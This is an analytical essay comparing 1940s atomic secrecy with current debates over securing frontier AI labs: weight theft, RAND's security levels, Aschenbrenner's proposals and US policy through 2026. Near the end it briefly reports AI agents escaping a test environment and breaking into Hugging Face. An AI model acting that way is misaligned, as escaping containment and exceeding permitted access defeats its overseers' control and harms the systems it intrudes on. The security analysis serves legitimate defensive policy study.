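# Atomic secrecy in the 1940s as evidence in arguments over AI lab security

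## Atomic secrecy in the 1940s and what an AI lab has to protect

Atomic secrecy began in 1939, when a few physicists tried to persuade their colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The United States government took over the practice during the Second World War, and Congress wrote it into law in 1946. People now often cite that decade when they argue about how to guard artificial intelligence (AI) companies, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

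Some people want frontier AI labs to have the protection that the US Army gave the Manhattan Project: cleared staff, guarded sites and tightly restricted information. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in 2024. Others point to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who warned Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 that secrecy towards the Soviet Union would lead to an arms race. These critics of secrecy also cite the 1946 plans to put an international authority in charge of the dangerous parts of the technology, and partly blame secrecy for the plans' failure.

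### The events in order

- December 1938: In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that neutrons split uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both exiles from Nazi rule, explain the result within weeks.
- 1939–40: The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard asks colleagues to hold back papers on fission. A French group publishes anyway in spring 1939, but by the summer of 1940 American physicists are withholding papers under a voluntary scheme.
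- 1942–45: The US Army runs the Manhattan Project. Its scientists test the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States drops two on Japan in August.
- June 1946: The American delegate Bernard Baruch presents a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The Soviet Union opposes it, and it never takes effect.
- August 1946: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act. It creates "restricted data", a legal category of atomic information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it.
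- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, four years after the American one.

### Physics, a design and the material

Whether "the secret" of the bomb leaked or held depends on what counts as the secret. The physics was hardly secret. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, so a large enough mass of uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction. Physicists had published the essentials of this by the end of 1939, and anyone with access to a good library could read them.

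A bomb design has to bring the uranium or plutonium together so fast that the reaction spreads through enough of the material before the heat blows it apart. In the uranium bomb, a gun fired one piece of uranium into another. In the plutonium bomb, a shell of explosives had to squeeze a metal sphere evenly from all sides, which was much harder to get right. The Manhattan Project kept these designs secret, but a spy could carry them out as drawings and numbers.

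Nobody could smuggle out the factories that made the material for the bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate it from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor. The United States built huge plants to separate uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. These plants took most of the project's budget of about two billion dollars. Without fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, nobody can turn a design into a bomb.

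Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, thinks written information matters less than governments suppose. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he said it is rarely enough for a technology of this kind, because somebody has to turn it into practice. He said that if he had plutonium and a description of the chemistry for converting it from one form to another, he would probably kill himself in the attempt. He finds that access to written information seldom explains which of the states that sought the bomb succeeded, and that cost, politics, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more.

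That is a strong argument against the idea that secrecy can stop a rival, but a weaker one against the idea that it can slow a rival down, as Wellerstein grants. If missing information adds a year or some expense to a rival's programme, it leaves more time for diplomacy. He calls this argument reasonable though hard to support with evidence. He also told D'Agostino that computer viruses are an exception to his rule, because the written code is already the finished technology. AI models are uncomfortably close to that exception.

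### What a frontier lab holds

The most obvious target is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists two things a thief would still need after copying the file. One is the model's architecture, the structure of the network that the numbers fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. The other is enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That price was for the chatbots of 2024. A model that works on one task for hours uses far more tokens, so running a stolen one at scale would now cost a significant amount, though still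 much less than training it.

A thief who had a model's weights could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and retrain it for other purposes, and nobody could switch it off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is that summarizes a document from the developer of the Claude models, describes a breach in April 2026 that could be stopped. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key through a flaw in a data collection platform, and for about two weeks they could reach models that included Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which was possible because the contractors had access to the models but not their weights. By contrast, RAND counted at least one earlier case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

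Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include among them ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and run it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

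Someone who steals an insight gains a better way to build models, not a finished model, and can use it in every later generation. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before publication could have made every language model he trained afterwards more usable, but he would have needed chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those resources could still sell the technique to someone better equipped.

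People disagree about how far better methods can replace hardware, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its models as competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget, partly because of algorithmic innovations. They also note that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research, and that analysts have put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Better methods therefore lowered the cost of training a given model, but the company still bought a very large amount of hardware.

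The third asset is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Someone who steals a truckload of chips can use them to run weights or test insights obtained elsewhere, but gets no model or research from the theft. An intruder who takes over a data-centre account can do the same for as long as the access lasts. Stolen weights need a modest amount of compute to be useful, but a stolen training method may need a vast amount.

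These assets correspond only partly to the atomic ones. Compute is somewhat like fissile material because it is physical, expensive and hard to do without. Insights resemble the physics or the design, depending on how general they are. Weights fit badly because, although they are information that can be copied across a border like a bomb design, a copied weight file is also the finished product. Stolen drawings of the plutonium bomb did not include the plutonium needed to build it.

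### RAND's five security levels

A call to guard an AI lab "like the Manhattan Project" is unclear about which attackers the lab should be able to stop. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to an attacker of a given strength.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
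| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority jobs | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme |
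| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no unauthorised devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A fully isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented information |

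Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers, or most of the attacks, that its level covers, but says only that one could plausibly claim this of SL5. In mid-2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

The scale is based on interviews with about thirty experts and a literature review, so it reflects informed opinion about what would work. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND does not promise that SL5 would keep out such a state.

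For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the same five attackers but list different defences, because insights are held in people's heads as well as on servers. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving workers only the information their tasks require. At the highest level, the defences include cleared staff, no remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Most of these would have been familiar in 1943 to a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. Twenty experts contributed to this report, and they disagreed sharply over such measures. Neither side denied the threat or the heavy burden of strong security, but they disagreed about whether a given lab's ideas are worth the disruption.

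Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes its ASL-3 protections as aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine software flaws that nobody else has found. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, minus protection against the most capable insiders, though the two scales don't match exactly and Anthropic doesn't claim that rating. The company adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard. This is probably reliable about Anthropic, since the admission is against its own interest, but it is only one company's opinion of its competitors.

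Outsiders cannot check much of how Anthropic protects its model weights. The company lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it redacted caveats on six of them. It also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing sites whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

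This is in some tension with Anthropic's own policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, the policy's third version requires security against insider threats and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, with RAND's SL4 as the named standard. Perhaps the policy covers employees with a grudge, while the risk report excludes insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service. Either way, Anthropic seems to be recommending that the industry meet a standard it thinks nobody has reached.

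### Hatz's review of 43 works

Scholars had been drawing lessons about AI from nuclear history for a decade before these documents appeared. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, or argued only for applying existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI.

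Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it;
- international security and strategy, such as deterrence between rival AI powers;
- international institutions and agreements, above all proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- safety regulation at home, with nuclear power plants as the model.

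Secrecy is a contested subject in the arguments over the 1940s. Katja Grace credits Szilard's efforts to keep fission research quiet with limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, having looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects that key AI ideas would leak even from a lab with the security of Los Alamos. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can also do harm by damaging deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

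Critics of the comparison say that the two technologies differ too much. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, whereas AI has uses across the economy, private firms lead its development, and software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the literature does not depend on the two being closely alike. The nuclear case supplies concepts for describing rivalry. It can also serve as a warning, sometimes because of a difference, as when a successful nuclear policy turns out to be unworkable for software. Finally, it can widen the options people take seriously, since American officials' proposal in 1946 to hand atomic energy to an international body makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss as fantasy.

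This is persuasive as a description of how scholars use the comparison, but weaker as a defence of it, because the selection rules admitted only authors who had already found nuclear history instructive enough to draw recommendations from it. Hatz also relays two cautions from those authors, that history cannot be rerun to test a lesson and that the atomic bomb is a single case.

The uses she defends are also the less demanding ones. She writes that copying a policy outright requires a close similarity between the two domains, which warnings and thought experiments do not. Guarding an AI lab as the army guarded Los Alamos would be copying a policy, so what the lab protects would have to resemble a bomb programme in the respects that made the fence useful. That is doubtful for a weight file, which needs no industrial plant like Oak Ridge.

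## Aschenbrenner's plan and the other calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks an AI model does resemble the bomb closely enough for the comparison to hold, and his argument begins with the file that contains the model's weights. He worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors, until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security, and the alleged reason for his dismissal was a leak of sensitive information. In June 2024 he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" deals with theft, and a later chapter, "The Project", deals with the government programme he expects to follow.

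### Why he thinks only a government can do it

Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans, to follow soon after, because AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement. He calls this an intelligence explosion, and he believes a lead of a few months could then decide a war. Someone who rejects this forecast has little reason to accept the rest of his argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not have done much for China.

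Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft just before the intelligence explosion begins. If China stole a model that could do an AI researcher's job, it could set thousands of copies to work and wipe out the American lead. Both countries would then race, and neither would have time to check that its systems were safe. He compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison fits because a stolen weight file would be an exact copy, but China would still need enough chips to run the model. Aschenbrenner thinks it might well have them, because he expects that China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States.

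He wants the labs to guard algorithmic insights even sooner. AGI did not exist in 2024, but he thought the labs were already inventing the methods behind it. By his estimate, better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as useful every year, which fits the eight-month halving time that RAND's researchers report. Several years of such insights would be worth ten to a hundred times more compute. American export controls, he guessed, raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. In his view, Washington was therefore going to great lengths to keep chips from China while the labs let an advantage of similar size leak through talk at parties in San Francisco. He also expected companies to run out of internet text to train on, so a rival who lacked the next method could not make up for it with more chips.

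Aschenbrenner's evidence of poor security is partly anecdotal, but one case comes from an indictment. According to prosecutors, a Google engineer copied AI code into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner says the engineer was caught only because he did other careless things, such as founding a start-up in China. Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give it some chance against the strongest states.

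Aschenbrenner thinks companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage. Quantitative trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He doubts that companies could stop a top-priority Chinese operation. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after a crash programme by the companies, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds of theft below ten per cent. Companies cannot threaten leakers with prison or vet staff as intelligence agencies do.

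That estimate is one person's opinion, and RAND thought only that labs would probably need the security agencies' help. An agency could provide that help by giving staff security clearances or attacking a lab's network to find its weak points, while the company stayed in charge. The government's record is mixed, as Aschenbrenner admits. His list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme on an isolated network.

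Moving from government help to government control therefore needs other arguments, although Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify it. He argues that a chief executive should not command superintelligence any more than a private nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing start-ups would rush through the dangerous period, because any that slowed down alone would fall behind, and that only a government could stop hostile states from using the technology.

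The measures he lists are severe:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical protection of the most secure military bases, including the centres that only run finished models;
- encryption inside the chips, and close inspection of everyone who supplies the hardware;
- research only in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified material;
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave;
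- strict compartmentalisation, with several people approving any code before it runs;
- continual test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND's 2024 report for the details, but he goes further than its lead author, Sella Nevo. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), for their AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far" from what SL5 requires, since most of a lab's work does not need direct access to the full weights of its best model. Part of the difference is that Aschenbrenner also wants to protect ideas.

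Some people object that such rules would slow American labs. Aschenbrenner replies that research at 90 per cent of full speed is worth more to the country than research at full speed that China copies at once. A company will not accept a 10 per cent handicap unless its competitors do too, so he wants every lab to bear it. This is a sound argument for common rules, but he assumes that every secret leaks immediately and completely. If China needed a year to make use of what it stole, the handicap would be harder to justify.

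Aschenbrenner presents the government project more as a forecast than a recommendation. In 2026 or 2027 officials would become frightened. By some point between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, the labs would "voluntarily" merge, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state, though he allows that the army might employ the researchers. He points out that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since the government never lets a contractor possess an assembled nuclear weapon.

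### The history he uses

Aschenbrenner tells the early history of the bomb mainly through Leo Szilard. In "Lock Down the Labs", Szilard asks American physicists to stop publishing on fission, and most of them rebuff him. They adopt secrecy just in time, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly withholds graphite measurements that might have corrected a German mistake. In the same chapter, Niels Bohr opposes Szilard's circle in 1939. As the physicist Edward Teller remembered it, Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics and that the group would never succeed in producing nuclear energy. Neither chapter mentions Bohr's warning of 1944.

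This history supports a government takeover less well than Aschenbrenner supposes. His best example of useful secrecy is Fermi's graphite result, which Fermi withheld voluntarily because a colleague asked him to, long before the army ran any of the work. Los Alamos had guards, clearances and censors, and Soviet spies still got in. Aschenbrenner could reply that Soviet intelligence tried much harder in America than German intelligence did, and that China today resembles the Soviet Union in this respect. That seems fair, but it makes the record of Los Alamos more relevant to his plan than the graphite story.

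In Aschenbrenner's account, the government was slow to act. After Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, which Szilard drafted, officials formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium that did very little. Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner adds that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee ignored its report for months. His date is a little early, since the British committee finished its report in July, but the American committee did neglect it. A full American effort began only in December 1941.

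Aschenbrenner concludes that Washington will again respond late and clumsily, as it did to Covid in March 2020, so it should start early. The same story could make a reader doubt that Washington should run the project. He partly shares that doubt, saying he isn't confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently, only that start-ups would do worse.

Aschenbrenner's model for relations with allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the bomb. They promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes a partnership of the US government, Western AI companies and allies such as Britain,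 Canada and the Netherlands. It rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable.

Aschenbrenner bases his plan for the rest of the world on the nuclear diplomacy of the 1950s and 1960s. In his Atoms for Peace speech of 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert that technology to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them, in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects and accepting restrictions.

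Aschenbrenner leaves out the control plans of 1946, although they are the closer precedent. By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and the NPT let the five countries that had already tested one keep theirs. In 1946 the United States alone had the bomb, as he hopes it will alone have superintelligence, and it asked the Soviet Union to accept controls before the Soviets had a weapon. The United States offered to give up its own bombs once the controls worked, which Aschenbrenner does not propose for superintelligence, and the Soviet Union still refused. Anyone who wants China to accept his terms has to explain why China would be easier to persuade than the Soviet Union was.

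Aschenbrenner rejects the wartime model on one point. He writes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that "we probably shouldn't repeat that". He suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He slightly overstates how little Congress knew, because the War Department briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944 to secure the money, but most members voted for the funds without knowing their purpose.

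### The Commission, Gladstone and the Los Alamos model

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, brought the idea to Congress in November 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) records that the Commission urged a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the highest defence priority. The Commission thus borrowed the funding and urgency of the 1940s project, while Aschenbrenner cared most about its security. He fears a well-funded race in which labs fail to protect their secrets, because the research would then advance China's AI too.

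Harris and Harris, the brothers who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how to secure such a project. They interviewed more than a hundred people, including special forces operators, lab researchers and former state hackers, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. They also looked at sabotage, which rarely comes up in arguments about secrets. One former operator judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a key component of a $2 billion data centre, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The brothers also found that one Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off. An attacker who controlled those chips would have a way into the servers.

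The Harris brothers therefore ask for a new data centre designed to be secure from the start, American production of critical parts, and a counterintelligence campaign to disrupt rival projects. They leave open whether the state should nationalise the labs, hire them as contractors or only offer them incentives. One lab researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a visit and urged him to recommend nationalisation.

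The report borrows little from the 1940s beyond the name. It proposes oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, to stop any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. Its standard for equipment comes from an intelligence official familiar with other weapons programmes, who said that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to final installation. The report acknowledges that perfect security is impossible. Much of it is hard to assess because most of the witnesses are anonymous and many details are blacked out.

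Tschirhart and Stockton draw most heavily on the wartime project. Their description of an AI Manhattan Project begins with Los Alamos, a town left off maps, where scientists lived behind a fence and could not discuss work at the dinner table. They then ask how much of that a modern lab could copy. The wartime project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and they say the FBI checked the background of every one. They think clearing AI researchers would be harder, because a check can take years and, by some measures, nearly half of the best researchers are originally from China. The policy analyst Dean Ball told them that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work for a start-up instead.

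The proposals describe a Los Alamos somewhat stricter than the real one. Residents could write letters, though censors read them, and the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole problem. The project also depended on foreigners. Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien when the United States entered the war. The army accepted the risk of employing foreigners because it needed them, and one of the spies at Los Alamos was a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. An AI project would face the same choice with Chinese-born researchers today.

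Tschirhart and Stockton also describe a problem that Los Alamos did not have. Customers use AI models over the internet, and Nevo told them that nobody has a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that users cannot extract sensitive information from it, including its weights. A rival can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, which a fence around the researchers would not prevent. The magazine later corrected the article to say that a national project would need SL5 only if keeping out top-priority state attackers were critical. That makes the level of protection depend on how much a rival wants the model, which fits RAND's scale better than a single wartime standard would.

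*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for an army role and draws a lesson about counterintelligence from the wartime project, whose security officers watched the sites and the cleared workers and coordinated with the FBI. The article also acknowledges that today's race relies on mathematics and model designs that are already widely known. There is therefore less to keep secret in AI than there was in the Manhattan Project, mostly data, weights and refinements of the training process.

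### Private origins, Apollo and the question of inevitability

The simplest objection is that the bomb began as a state project and AI did not, which is why a commentary in Mint calls the two "polar opposites". The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues that private firms helped enrich the uranium and build the lunar module, but that the government scheduled and coordinated the work, and nobody does this for AI.

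Aschenbrenner can reasonably answer that the bomb did not begin as a state project either. In 1939 fission research belonged to university physicists, and his account of Szilard and the Uranium Committee describes how the state took it over. He thinks AI is now at that stage. But a takeover would be much larger now, because a frontier lab has customers, investors and data centres worth billions, whereas the government could absorb fission research cheaply when Fermi was waiting for $6,000.

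The private owners of AI are a reason for concern. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, points out that the American president answers to voters and can be impeached, while AI executives answer to investors, and that armies keep nuclear weapons under guard, while companies try to sell AI models to as many people as possible. Aschenbrenner would agree with all of this, but the article recommends oversight and regulation of every company instead of a merged national lab. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow in a crisis that changes every week.

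Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large state programme but would model it on the Apollo moon landings. Matt Chessen has worked as a diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, which would be some $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project had one secret military purpose, they argue, while Apollo was public, civilian and useful in many fields. AGI would be a general-purpose technology, so the country that gains most will be the one that applies it most widely, not necessarily the one that invents it. They also fear for public trust, because American nuclear power's association with the bomb helped to turn the public against it, although by their count it has killed only 11 people in 70 years.

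They think an attempt to keep AGI knowledge secret would probably fail and would hold back American progress, and that a race to build power plants and data centres would favour China. They also worry that the Manhattan Project label could provoke a militarised race. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks also make the last point, Fortune (2025) reported.

Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which came later. Boeing likewise built the B-29 and B-47 bombers for the air force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expects companies to develop civilian superintelligence once the dangerous period has passed. The disagreement is about timing. If AGI spreads through the economy over decades, the Apollo model looks better, but if one lab could gain a decisive military lead within a year, the delay he describes might be justified. Chessen and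 Martell still support security, calling the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft. An Apollo programme could therefore guard its weights and still publish much of its science.

The strongest objection to the forecast is that the government need not take over the AI industry, even though AI will matter enormously to armies. Electricity, steel, explosives and jet engines do too, and the United States nationalised none of these industries to keep its weapons secret. It buys ordinary inputs from private firms and guards the last steps, such as the design of a bomber. If AGI is a similar input, the Pentagon can keep its own applications secret and leave the industry alone. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the model itself being the weapon, which is more plausible for a system that can carry out a cyberattack on request than for one that needs secret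 data and special equipment before it has any military use.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

Philipp Dubach, who writes a personal blog, compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). He found that most of the predictions about computing and electricity held up well, and most of the political ones did not. No labs had merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Export controls had loosened, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25 per cent cut of the revenue. Dubach notes that some deadlines run to 2028 or later. He also calls the plan a nationalisation, which is stronger than what Aschenbrenner wrote.

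Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. An executive order that November made a similar comparison in launching the Genesis Mission, which put the national laboratories to work on science with AI. But most of the money for building AI infrastructure was private. OpenAI's Stargate venture alone planned to spend $500 billion over four years. That is more per year than the Manhattan Project's share of national income would amount to today.

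The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic did not become the partnership Aschenbrenner had in mind. The company signed a $200 million contract and then lost it, according to War on the Rocks, because it would not give up its limits on using its model in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and courts found the label unlawful. The dispute was over how the military could use the model, not over the security of its weights.

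In June 2026 Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Owning shares would give the state part of the profits and perhaps a vote, but it would not by itself make data centres more secure.

Aschenbrenner had imagined that an AI system hacking critical systems on its own might frighten Washington into action. A similar shock came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other incidents followed. The White House responded by obtaining a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej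 Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026), and the White House was also considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

Days later Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is a committee, though the choice of an intelligence chief might suggest the project that Aschenbrenner foresaw. It will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* It had 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the proper role of the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its charter also covers the reporting of hacks and breaches and the government's response under existing powers.

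Espionage did reach the agenda. That autumn the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed research and product plans. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton, commenting on the case, called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". He did not say that a state was behind this device, and the charge is unproven. If it is true, it supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about insiders, since the accused was allowed in the building.

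CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments address harm that the models could do to others, while Aschenbrenner's list is meant to protect the models from outsiders. Some measures, such as isolated networks and close monitoring, would serve both purposes, but none of the dated commitments requires security clearances, SCIFs or a defence against foreign intelligence services.

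Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true. The AI companies were still privately owned in November 2026, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize them. Ackerman (2026), *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, makes this demand from the left. His stated purpose is to take a dangerous technology away from its rich owners, not to keep it secret from China.

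## The graphite measurements withheld in 1940

In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. A few months later a German physicist measured much higher absorption, and the German project turned to heavy water. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that this choice "ultimately doomed" the German bomb. The wartime reports give little support to that claim, and they make it doubtful that publishing Fermi's figure would have changed much.

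### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard had been trying to keep work on chain reactions quiet for years before anyone measured graphite. In 1933, as a refugee in London, he thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, though nobody yet knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea and transferred the patent to the British navy. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, could not tell whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it. By her account, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, the patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military.

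News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to say nothing about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him until it was too late to keep the idea secret. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently, as Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would work.

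In March Szilard and several colleagues met Niels Bohr at Princeton. Experiments at Columbia had just shown that each fission released about two neutrons, and they wanted Bohr's help in keeping this from Germany. He refused, partly because he didn't believe in the bomb. He had worked out that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235, and he said that separating enough of it would mean turning the whole country into a factory. He was roughly right about the effort, but wrong to assume that no government would make it. In Ord's account, Bohr opposed secrecy in physics because he believed that the world's progress depended on a completely open science that stood above national disputes. He argued for openness on different grounds in 1944, because by then he knew that the bomb was coming.

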